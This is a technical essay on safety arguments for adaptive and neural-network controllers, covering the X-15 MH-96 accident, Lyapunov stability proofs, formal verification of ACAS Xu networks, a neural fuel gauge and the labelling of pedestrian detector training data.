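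Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported malfunction lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The MH-96 drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

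The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the accident but did not start it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident, and that structural loads from the oscillation the MH-96 induced destroyed the aircraft. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

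The engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. This resembles the one-gain example, because a control surface moving at its maximum rate falls behind its commands, much as a delayed actuator does. According to NASA (2015), people regarded the oscillation as benign within its own subsystem, but it became fatal when combined with other failures. Investigators later analysed it with describing functions, an early twentieth-century technique for predicting when a nonlinear system will oscillate. Orr, one of them, thought that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the oscillation.

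Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96, then used later theory to design a provably correct adaptive controller. Their work addresses the control-theory part of the accident. A safety case must also cover testing and the decision to abort, because a better adaptation rule would not have made anyone test the motor at high altitude or made ground control abort the flight.

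NASA was more conservative with the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The designers kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part, which increases the response when the tracking error is too large and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. They tied the design to classical stability margins. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than a hundred trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

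### The FAA's five objectives in practice

Wilkinson and colleagues' five safety objectives combine most of these lessons. The right-hand column below applies each objective to the one-gain controller with γ = 1 and the delayed actuator.

| Objective | Techniques in the FAA study | The one-gain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Establish stability and convergence during development | A proof, such as a Lyapunov proof, with written assumptions and limits | Prove that dV/dt = −x², and record that this assumes constant a, no delay and exact measurement |
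| Ensure both during flight | Limits on inputs and learned values, and a monitor with recovery logic | Cap k at 5, and change controller if x keeps growing |
| Let the adaptive part control only when appropriate | Logic that engages or disengages it, using vehicle health monitoring | Use a fixed gain of 4 until the monitoring detects a failure |
| Avoid dangerous transients when switching | Gradual fading, and learning before engagement | Move from the fixed gain to the learned one over a short interval |
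| Avoid adapting to noise or drifting | A dead band, and updates only when the signals are informative | Hold k constant while the measured x is below 0.3 |

The first two objectives complement each other. A proof depends on stated assumptions, and under the study's objectives, engineers define monitors that detect violations of those assumptions and specify how the system responds. For the one-gain controller, the delay violates an assumption of the proof, so engineers would need either a new proof that includes the delay or evidence for the cap.

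To stabilise the system, k must exceed a, so a controller with k capped at 5 cannot handle damage that pushes a to 5 or beyond. Engineers would have to show that such damage is rare enough, or that no controller could have saved the aircraft anyway. The dead band has a smaller drawback, since in the ideal system it stops the gain at about 4.22 instead of 4.24. Noise of typical size 0.1 would seldom restart the adaptation.

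On the X-15, the third objective would have addressed the MH-96 staying engaged after the pilot had taken manual control. But the study's scheme was still incomplete. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a way to group the learned states into a manageable number of equivalent classes and a way to measure how much of the learned space the verification had covered, but they knew of no technique for either.

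### A neural network in the loop

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put a learning neural network into the controller of a modified F-15. The aircraft had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, which let engineers imitate damage by changing the airflow over the wings. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe a design in which a conventional component uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed to produce the motion the pilot wants. If damage makes the model wrong, the actual motion differs from the desired motion, and the network learns a correction during flight. The network, a Sigma-Pi type, applies fixed functions to its inputs, multiplies the results together in various combinations, and adds up the products using adjustable weights.

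Gupta and colleagues simulated canard failures at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The network noticeably reduced the initial disturbance when the canards moved in the wrong direction, but made essentially no difference when they moved too far in the right direction. It did not change the aircraft's response to later pilot commands.

Flight results were mixed as well. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests of an F-15 with a simulated frozen stabilator, one of the horizontal tail surfaces. Pilots flew in formation with and without the network's adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. A stability proof for the aircraft and network alone leaves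 out the pilot, who is also a controller and responds with a delay.

The programme developed three kinds of check on the network while it learns. One of them, Gupta and colleagues' confidence tool, treats the weights as uncertain and calculates an interval around the network's output. In the simulated canard failure, the interval was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure, and narrowed again as the network learned. An uncertainty estimate should behave this way, but using a wide interval as the trigger for disconnecting the network is a problem, because it would disconnect the network just after the failure, when the aircraft may need it most.

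Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, studied a version of the system with a different type of network, which adds neurons as it learns. Their novelty detector learns the pattern of ordinary data and flags departures from it, then uses the size and duration of a departure to distinguish a real failure from a passing disturbance. They monitor stability with Lyapunov functions when the network learns from each data point as it arrives, and attach a measure of confidence to each output when it learns from stored batches. In tests with simulated failures, the detector found the failures and filtered out the passing disturbances. Liu and colleagues still doubted that any single measure could reliably indicate correct operation.

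A Lyapunov monitor gives weaker evidence than a Lyapunov proof, because the monitor can show that learning has been settling down for the last few seconds, while the proof covers all future operation if its assumptions hold. This difference applies to any adaptive controller, neural or not.

Proofs also have a weakness, because they concern equations and not code. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, examined a research model of the F-15 controller from 2001. They ran 487 simulations with varied controller settings, and slightly more than half ended with outputs that were not valid numbers. The failures disappeared when they removed the networks. A model checker, a program that systematically searches the states software can reach, traced the error to a value the code passed to an exponential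 function without checking its size. Limiting that value fixed the error. In the York group's terms, the fault was in the engine and not in the learned rules, so ordinary software verification was the right remedy.

### What a small network does to the proof

The F-15's Sigma-Pi network is simpler to analyse than it might seem because its weights only multiply fixed functions. Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is an unknown function, and that some ideal set of weights w* would reproduce f with an error ε(x):

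f(x) = w*·φ(x) + ε(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of fixed functions, and the dot means multiplying each by its weight and adding the results. The controller uses its current weights w to cancel f and adds ordinary feedback of strength c:

u = −cx − w·φ(x), with dw/dt = γxφ(x)

The Lyapunov function has the same form as before, with one squared term for each weight, and differentiating it gives

dV/dt = −cx² + xε(x)

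If the network can fit f exactly, the last term vanishes and the earlier result still holds. Otherwise, V is certain to fall only while x is larger than ε̄/c, where ε̄ is the largest fitting error. Closer to zero, V can rise and the weights can drift, so designers add leakage or a hard limit on the weights. They can then prove that x enters a band around zero and stays there, but no longer that it reaches zero.

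The proof assumes that the fixed functions can fit the damaged aircraft to within ε̄. They will do so only over some region of flight, so engineers must also show that x never leaves that region. The proof also assumes that the control still acts in the expected direction. If damage reversed its effect, the controller would push the wrong way and learning would make matters worse. The warnings about delay and unmodelled dynamics still apply. Thompson and colleagues complain that designers usually obtain such bounds by limiting how far the system can adapt or by simplifying the aircraft unrealistically.

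These assumptions aren't special to networks. The proof for drone G, which corrects for wing damage with three adjustable gains, needs them too, since a sum of three terms can only approximate the aerodynamics of a broken wing. If drone N used a Sigma-Pi network with 300 weights, its proof would have 297 more squared terms than drone G's but no new step. The evidence could still be harder to get, because an engineer can examine the error of a three-term formula fairly directly, while it is difficult to establish a bound on a network's error under damage that nobody has simulated. This is a difference in degree if the test is whether the argument needs a new form of inference.

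### Deep networks that adapt in flight

In a deep network, adjustable weights feed into other adjustable weights through several layers, so the unknown errors no longer enter the equations as a simple sum. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. This transformer starts untrained and adjusts the weights in all its layers during flight. The rule for changing the weights still uses the tracking error, a leakage term and a hard limit on the size of the weights. The Lyapunov function again adds half the squared tracking error to a weighted sum of squared weight errors.

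The new difficulty is that Akbari and colleagues approximate the effect of the weight errors by a straight line, which leaves a remainder term that can grow with the square of those errors. The proof still holds if the feedback and the leakage are strong enough and the system starts close enough to its target. Because the disturbances in their model are random, the proof shows that the errors stay within a bound with at least a calculated probability.

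The theorem is of limited use in a safety case for two reasons. First, the required strength of the feedback depends on the largest fitting error and the size of the random disturbances. Akbari and colleagues treat the bounds on both as unknown, so engineers would have to estimate them by other means to confirm that the feedback is strong enough. Second, the theorem's bound on the combined tracking and weight error is loose. For a 90% probability, it is more than four times the size of the largest set of weights that the designers allow. The evidence that the aircraft stays close to its path therefore comes mainly from a flight test, in which a quadrotor flew a figure of eight for 240 seconds with a root mean square error of about 22 centimetres. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one trajectory and no structural damage.

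*LyLA-Therm* (2025) uses the same tools to prove a similar probabilistic bound for a deep network whose weight updates include random exploration that fades as learning progresses. Weight drift also remains a practical concern. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) simulates a hypersonic vehicle that uses several networks, one of them with leakage. That network's weights contracted over time, while the other networks' weights followed a steady trend. Without leakage, its weights followed a steady trend too.

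### Proofs that hold for any learned value

All the proofs so far depend on how the controller learns. A different approach restricts the structure of the network so that the system is stable whatever values the weights take. This avoids having to determine afterwards whether the system is stable. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron in the loop, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

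The simplest version of the argument relies on the small-gain theorem. Suppose that the aircraft with its conventional controller amplifies any disturbance by a factor of at most 2, and that the network amplifies its inputs by a factor of at most 0.4. A signal that goes once around the loop then shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size, so it cannot build up. This holds whatever the network's weights are, as long as its amplification never exceeds 0.4. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Balta and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) describes a network layer that enforces such a limit by design, so the training algorithm can choose any parameters.

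Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, aim for a less restrictive design. They start with a conventional controller that already stabilises the machine and an observer, which is a model that predicts the next measurement. The network receives the difference between the predicted and actual measurements and adds a correction to the conventional controller's command. Under suitable conditions, any stable network leaves the whole system stable, and Barbara and colleagues use a type of network that is stable for every setting of its parameters. They also found that when a nonlinear machine faces unknown disturbances and its sensors measure only part of its state, the strongest form of stability can fail and a weaker form holds instead. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) similarly adds a neural network to a stabilising flight controller,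 and engineers can train the network entirely in simulation.

These results settle part of the question about claim 5, whether engineers can describe a safe set of weights for a network. They can for stability, and with the right architecture the set contains every possible value. Drone N could therefore have a simpler stability argument than drone G, whose three gains need explicit limits.

The guarantee has two gaps for a drone that adapts to damage. First, it usually applies to each fixed setting of the parameters, but a system that keeps changing between settings can become unstable even if each one is stable on its own. Learning during flight would therefore need a further proof about how fast or in what way the weights may change. Second, Barbara and colleagues need a conventional controller that stabilises the machine, and *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization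 Guarantees* (2025) similarly assumes a system that is already stable. A drone that its conventional controller can no longer stabilise after wing damage meets neither condition, and that is the case for which the York group wanted adaptation.

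## Does a network that no longer learns need a different argument?

A frozen network doesn't learn in flight, so nobody has to prove that such learning is harmless. It is an ordinary fixed function, a kind of system engineers have plenty of experience with. A fuel gauge provides the best evidence that such a network needs no special safety argument.

### A network in place of a table

Aircraft fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond nonlinearly, so no simple formula converts the sensor signals into a fuel quantity. Conventional gauges use a lookup table. Engineers calculate its entries with a detailed computer model of the fuel system, and the gauge interpolates between them in flight. Wilkinson and colleagues describe two drawbacks: the table takes up a lot of memory and has a separate dimension for every sensor, even though the signals are related.

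The aerospace manufacturer Goodrich and the research firm Barron Associates developed a neural network to replace the table. They trained it on data from the same computer model and checked it against separate data during training, to make sure it fitted the general relationship and not just the examples. Then they froze it. They also showed mathematically that its output could not vary wildly between the test points.

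Wilkinson and colleagues, researchers at NASA and Honeywell, conclude that because the network was fixed, using it raises much the same concerns as using a conventional gauge, provided somebody has thoroughly reviewed the network's nonlinear behaviour. Their conclusion is not FAA policy. They list five safety considerations for networks of this kind, and each has a fairly close equivalent for the lookup table.

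| Frozen network | Lookup table |
|---|---|
| The training data represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly | The entries come from a correct model and cover every fuel state |
| Independent data confirm that training reached an acceptable solution | Engineers compare the table with the model at points between the entries |
| Nonlinear behaviour is safe over the whole operating range, not just at test points | Interpolation is accurate enough everywhere |
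| Learning cannot restart in service | Nothing can overwrite the table in service |
| The design addresses the other safety concerns for conventional systems of its type | The same |

In the first row, the training data take the place of a written requirement. If they don't include the case of a half-empty tank in a steep climb, nothing else in the network's design makes up for the omission, but a table calculated from the same incomplete set of cases would be missing it too.

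The two designs differ most in the third row. An interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest of the neighbouring entries, so a table with good entries can't give a wild reading, but a network can. Wilkinson and colleagues' main safety concern about frozen networks is that they may respond unsafely in some region of the inputs that verification did not cover.

### Bounding the error between test points

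Suppose that a gauge has a single sensor, which measures fuel depth from 0 to 100 centimetres. Engineers test the network at every whole centimetre, and in all 101 tests it is within 5 kilograms of the computer model. Three more neurons could then add this to its output, where x is the depth:

2000·max(0, x − 50) − 4000·max(0, x − 50.5) + 2000·max(0, x − 51)

The sum is zero at every depth the engineers tested, so the network still passes all 101 tests. But at 50.5 centimetres, it overstates the fuel by 1,000 kilograms.

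To rule out such spikes, engineers need a limit on how fast the output can change. Let e be the largest error at any test point and h the spacing between test points. Let L₁ and L₂ be the fastest rates at which the network's output and the true quantity can change. Every depth is within h/2 of a test point. Between that depth and the test point, the network's output changes by at most L₁h/2 and the true quantity by at most L₂h/2, and at the test point itself the two differ by at most e. Therefore

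error anywhere ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂)h/2

If the true quantity changes by at most 30 kilograms per centimetre and the network's output by at most 40, testing every centimetre limits the error to 5 + 70 × 0.5 = 40 kilograms. Testing every millimetre takes 1,001 tests and reduces the limit to 8.5 kilograms. With the spike, the network's output could change by as much as 2,040 kilograms per centimetre, which raises the limit for one-centimetre spacing to 1,040 kilograms. The engineers would see from this limit that there was a problem, even though every test had passed.

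Engineers get e from the tests and L₂ from the shape of the tank, since its widest cross-section determines how much fuel one centimetre can hold. They have to get L₁ from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer of neurons like those in the spike, they can multiply each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight, ignore the signs and add up the results. For the spike alone this gives 8,000, four times its true steepest slope, because the three neurons partly cancel each other. This method is safe, but it can greatly overestimate the slope.

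The same reasoning and formula apply to the interpolated table, whose rate of change engineers can calculate from neighbouring entries. For both the network and the table, the result limits the error relative to the computer model, so any error in the model itself must be added.

The formula still holds with several inputs if engineers measure distance by the largest change in any single input. L₁ and L₂ are then the most each quantity can change when all the inputs move by up to one unit, so they tend to be larger. The number of tests is a much bigger problem. Five inputs with 101 values each give about 10.5 billion combinations, which a computer running a million tests per second could test in about three hours. Ten inputs give 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, which would take the same computer about 3.5 million years.

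A lookup table at this spacing would also need 10²⁰ entries, which is too many to build, so no one would need to argue that it was safe. A network with ten inputs, or even ten thousand, is easier to build because developers can train it on whatever examples they have, and it will still produce an output for every other input. The safety argument then has to address the inputs that the examples don't cover.

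### Proving something about every input in a region

Formal verification reasons about whole regions of inputs at once, which avoids counting individual points. It is most developed for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

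For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to know whether its output can exceed 1. Each term is at most 1, so adding the two limits shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting the problem on the first neuron gives two cases, which together cover all of the infinitely many inputs. If x is positive or zero, the second term is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

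A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10⁹⁰. But a verification tool calculates limits on each neuron's value as it runs, and these often show that only one of a neuron's two cases is possible. In *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the limits often determined the case for all the others.

They tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns. As with the fuel gauge, the networks were meant to replace a lookup table. The table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, while the 45 networks needed less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network according to its previous recommendation and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons in six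 hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible recommendations, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

For each desired property, Katz and colleagues searched for an input that violated it. If the search covered every case without finding one, the property was proved. Their results for ten properties were mixed:

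- In two sets of encounters with another aircraft directly ahead, they proved for 42 networks that the recommendation is never "clear of conflict".
- With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a set limit. They proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.
- One network violated a property about which turns it may recommend when the vertical separation is large. Its recommendation disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.
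- Another property failed for 35 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous recommendation, and the property had not allowed for that.

The last result shows that a failed check can reveal a mistake in the property rather than the network, much as a failed test of ordinary software can reveal a mistake in the test. Such checks have also found real faults in other networks. In a talk, Cofer (2023) described a collision avoidance network that failed to turn the aircraft away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

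Katz and colleagues argue that such proofs are necessary because even 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in earlier certification work, can't rule out a faulty region in a continuous function. For a network with five inputs, formal verification can close the gap between test points without needing an explicit L₁.

### Correct recommendations and colliding aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single recommendation, but a collision results from a series of recommendations and the aircraft's response to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together to find out whether the prototype prevents collisions. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every recommendation immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant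 speed.

They started from the outcome to be avoided, two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they calculated which earlier positions could have led there, given what the networks would have recommended. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which divided the collision states into about 1.27 million groups.

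The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, and the system started turning only when the intruder came within its range of about 60,000 feet, which was too late. In a more disturbing case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the system's aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back and caused the collision. In a third, the recommendation switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The physical situation had barely changed, but one of the network's inputs had jumped from one end of its range to the other.

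Random simulation would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in level flight, in batches of 1.5 million, and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches contained none. The level-flight simulations never produced a near-collision with the system's aircraft flying faster than about 450 feet per second, but the backwards search found one at about 880 feet per second.

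It is not clear that the networks caused these failures. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table that the networks replaced, so some of the dangerous recommendations might already have been in the table. The collision caused by limited range could presumably have happened with any controller with the same range. A reviewer who checked that every table entry gave sensible advice, but never simulated an encounter, would also have missed such problems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2019 paper, had already argued that verification must include the aircraft's dynamics, and verified two notional systems this way.

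Bak and Tran did prove the rounded version safe when they restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't extend to the original networks without rounding, and it checks for collisions only once per second. But it suggests a direct way to make a frozen network resemble conventional technology. If the software rounds every input before passing it to the network, the network has a finite number of possible inputs and behaves like a large lookup table. Engineers can run the network on every possible input, whatever its size or internal structure. The approach requires a small number of inputs, for the same reason a table does.

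Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analyze the physics separately from the network. They first prove that a set of rules about permitted actions prevents collisions for an unlimited time, then use a verification tool to check that the network always chooses a permitted action.

Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. Suppose that the car is closing at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes a new decision every second. It needs 10 metres to stop closing, and holding its speed for one more second would use up another 10. The rules therefore allow it to hold its speed only if the gap is more than 20 metres. For closing speed v, decision interval T and braking B, the gap must exceed

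vT + v²/(2B)

The verification tool then searches for any situation where the gap is smaller and the network would not brake. Most such tools accept only linear conditions, and v² is not linear, so Teuber and colleagues developed a way to break nonlinear conditions into linear pieces. For networks that avoid collisions by climbing or descending, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe regions in others.

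The proof about the rules doesn't mention a network, so it would also apply to a lookup table or hand-written code that passed the same check. It has the same inductive form as the argument for a controller that keeps adapting: each permitted action leaves the car in a situation where another permitted action is available. Only the check on the network uses special tools, and it serves the same purpose as any other evidence that software obeys a rule.

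### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved considerably since 2017. An annual competition compares them on shared problems. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. These problems include the five on which Katz and colleagues had run out of time.

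The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, by either a proof or a violation. The results depend heavily on the type of problem:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a controller stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu recommendations | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
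| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The problems in the first row combine the controller, the machine's motion and a safety certificate into a single network, and the tools check the certificate for every state within set limits. So for small systems, general-purpose tools can now check the whole control loop as well as single outputs.

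The networks that estimate remaining life resemble the fuel gauge, since they turn sensor readings into one number. They have at least 400 inputs, so testing on a grid would be hopeless, but the tools settled all 62 problems. Many of these problems are local, however. Some concern whether the estimate stays steady when between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around one recorded case. A proof for the inputs around one case covers infinitely many inputs but only a tiny part of the operating range. A collection of such proofs doesn't amount to the third consideration for frozen networks, which concerns the entire range. The image problems are also local, as each concerns tiny changes to the pixels of one picture.

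Eight of the thirteen tools also reported at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN reported one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, reported 94. Engineers can confirm a reported violation by running the network on that input, but a reported proof is harder to check. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check. In the meantime, a safety case that relies on one of these tools needs evidence that the tool is trustworthy, just as it would for a compiler or a tool that verifies ordinary code.

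Rounding errors are a further complication, because many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results. In borderline cases, a property could hold for the mathematical network but fail for the one in service. Conventional control software has this problem too, but a network performs many more operations in which small errors can accumulate.

The effort needed to build these tools seems to be falling quickly. Vibecheck took second place, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors. Its developers built it in about two months, and an AI coding assistant produced most of it.

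### Why the fuel gauge was an easy case

The fuel gauge had few enough inputs for engineers to tabulate the whole function, so they could cover the operating range by testing the network at chosen points and bounding its error between them. The computer model gave the correct answer for any combination of inputs, so the engineers could generate as much training and verification data as they needed. The error was also measured in kilograms, so if the gauge may be wrong by 40 kilograms, the crew can carry 40 kilograms more fuel.

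The argument is harder to make for ACAS Xu, although its networks also have few inputs and a reference table. Suppose that engineers could show that each score was within 40 points of the table's. The network might still recommend a different turn where the table's two lowest scores are less than 80 points apart, and engineers can't correct a turn in the wrong direction by adding a margin. Agreement with the table is also useful only if the table's recommendations keep the aircraft apart, which engineers have to show by analysing whole encounters. A fuel gauge avoids most of this last problem because its reading doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank a second later.

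None of these conditions depends on whether the function is a neural network. A controller design found by a genetic algorithm and then fixed would also be easy to check if it had few inputs and a trusted model to compare it with, and hard to check otherwise. So for the fuel gauge, the frozen network differs from conventional technology in degree. Engineers have to work harder to obtain L₁, but they use it in the same inference. For a network that recognises objects in camera images, analysing the weights might still produce L₁. But no reference gives the right answer for every possible image, so engineers can measure e only on labelled images and cannot calculate L₂.

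## Which features of learned components do other adaptive systems lack?

A pedestrian detector takes an image from a car's camera, draws a box around each person, and scores how likely each box is to contain a person. Suppose a carmaker trains a neural network to do this on labelled street photographs and freezes it before the car goes on sale. Like the fuel-gauge network, the detector is then a fixed function, but engineers have no trusted model to compare it with. Six of its features might justify a separate kind of safety argument, but only if other adaptive systems lack them, so we need to look for each one in adaptive controllers, Bayesian networks, designs found by genetic algorithms, and lookup tables.

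### A requirement made of examples

A carmaker wants its pedestrian detector to find every pedestrian, but nobody can write this as a rule about pixels. Instead, annotators draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of images, and training produces a function that roughly reproduces the boxes. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules that govern a program's behaviour, and now an algorithm infers them from data. The specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

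Annotators' written instructions rely on the judgement they are meant to define. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces the rules of Waymo, a robotaxi company, which require a label on every visible object that "can be recognized as a pedestrian". The rules are precise about borderline cases. Someone on a bicycle is a cyclist, someone on a kick scooter is a pedestrian, and a child in a stroller gets a separate box from the adult pushing it. But in ordinary cases, a pedestrian is whatever the annotator recognises as one. Other datasets define pedestrians differently. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the Caltech dataset labels people who are sitting down or walking through an enclosed skyway as pedestrians, and has a "person?" label with no clear rule for using it.

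Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how many mistakes such a specification can contain. They took 1,497 street images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, in which the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians with boxes. Crowd workers marked every human they could find, and at least 11 people then answered simple questions about each box. Counting only clear cases of reasonable size, Penquitt and colleagues found 97 pedestrians with no box and 109 with a badly placed one, together at least 18% of the total. Automatic tools for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

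The wording of the question also affected the number of errors. Asking the workers only "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing introduced far fewer, but doubled the number of answers. For a safety case, a wrong training label is a mistake in the requirement. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the test will count the detection of a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked as a false alarm.

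Engineers can still write requirements about the training examples. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, considers a detector that has failed before on pedestrians pushing bicycles. The requirement to identify these pedestrians becomes a requirement that the training set contain enough of them, and the evidence is an analysis showing that it does. A separate confidence argument supports the claim that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

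Part of the requirement is also ordinary physics. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by cause, such as a crowd or an object hiding them, and includes a braking calculation. With its values, a car travelling at 8.33 metres per second (30 km/h) on a slippery road needs 0.4 seconds to process an image and then brakes with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Its stopping distance is

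8.33 × 0.4 + 8.33²/(2 × 0.3 × 9.81) ≈ 15 metres

Engineers can derive the requirement that the car must detect everyone in its path from at least 15 metres away, but they need examples to specify who counts as "everyone".

The other adaptive systems mostly avoid this problem because of what people use them for. An adaptive flight controller has a reference model that defines the right response, and the fuel table has a computer model. A genetic algorithm usually has an explicit scoring function. But a genetic algorithm used to design a pedestrian detector would have to score candidates by counting their matches with labelled images. A Bayesian network that learned its probabilities from labelled cases would inherit the labelling errors too.

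### Weights that nobody can trace to a requirement

A single weight has no engineering meaning on its own. Suppose part of a network computes v·max(0, wx). For positive x, the output is 6x whether w = 2 and v = 3, w = 6 and v = 1, or w = 0.01 and v = 600. An engineer who inspects only w therefore learns nothing about the size of the output. By contrast, an engineer can interpret each of drone G's three gains separately.

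*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) concludes that trained components can't meet the traceability objectives of software standards and that structural coverage is ineffective for them. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that a single randomly chosen input can easily cover 100% of the code.

Aviation's strictest coverage measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that this is either trivial or intractable for neural networks. It is trivial for neurons with smooth activation functions, which have no branches to cover. It is intractable for rectified linear units because each one contains a branch, and a network may have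 millions of them.

Researchers have invented coverage measures for neurons. One family, which *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates, requires tests in which each neuron independently affects the neurons in the next layer. It is unclear whether high structural coverage helps find faults. *Machine Learning Testing* describes initial experiments with natural inputs in which a test set's structural coverage did not correlate strongly with the number of inputs the network misclassified. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) rejects covering each parameter as neither feasible nor useful, because the behaviour depends on all the parameters together.

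Interpretability research, the attempt to explain what the parts of a trained network do, might restore some traceability. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating domain into many small pieces, which for the car might include "children crossing in fog". Engineers would specify the required behaviour for each piece, with sample inputs and outputs, and then use explanation methods to find which parts of the network contribute to that behaviour. Thomas and Conrad expect this to solve the traceability problem at least partly, but it is still only a proposal. They know of no generally accepted way to restore structural coverage.

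Coverage is harder to restore because showing that the network does nothing unintended requires engineers to account for every element, including any that matter only for images nobody has tried. To show that it implements the requirement about children in fog, they need to find some elements that respond to such children. Interpretability has made this more plausible, but I see little sign in this work that it has helped engineers account for every element.

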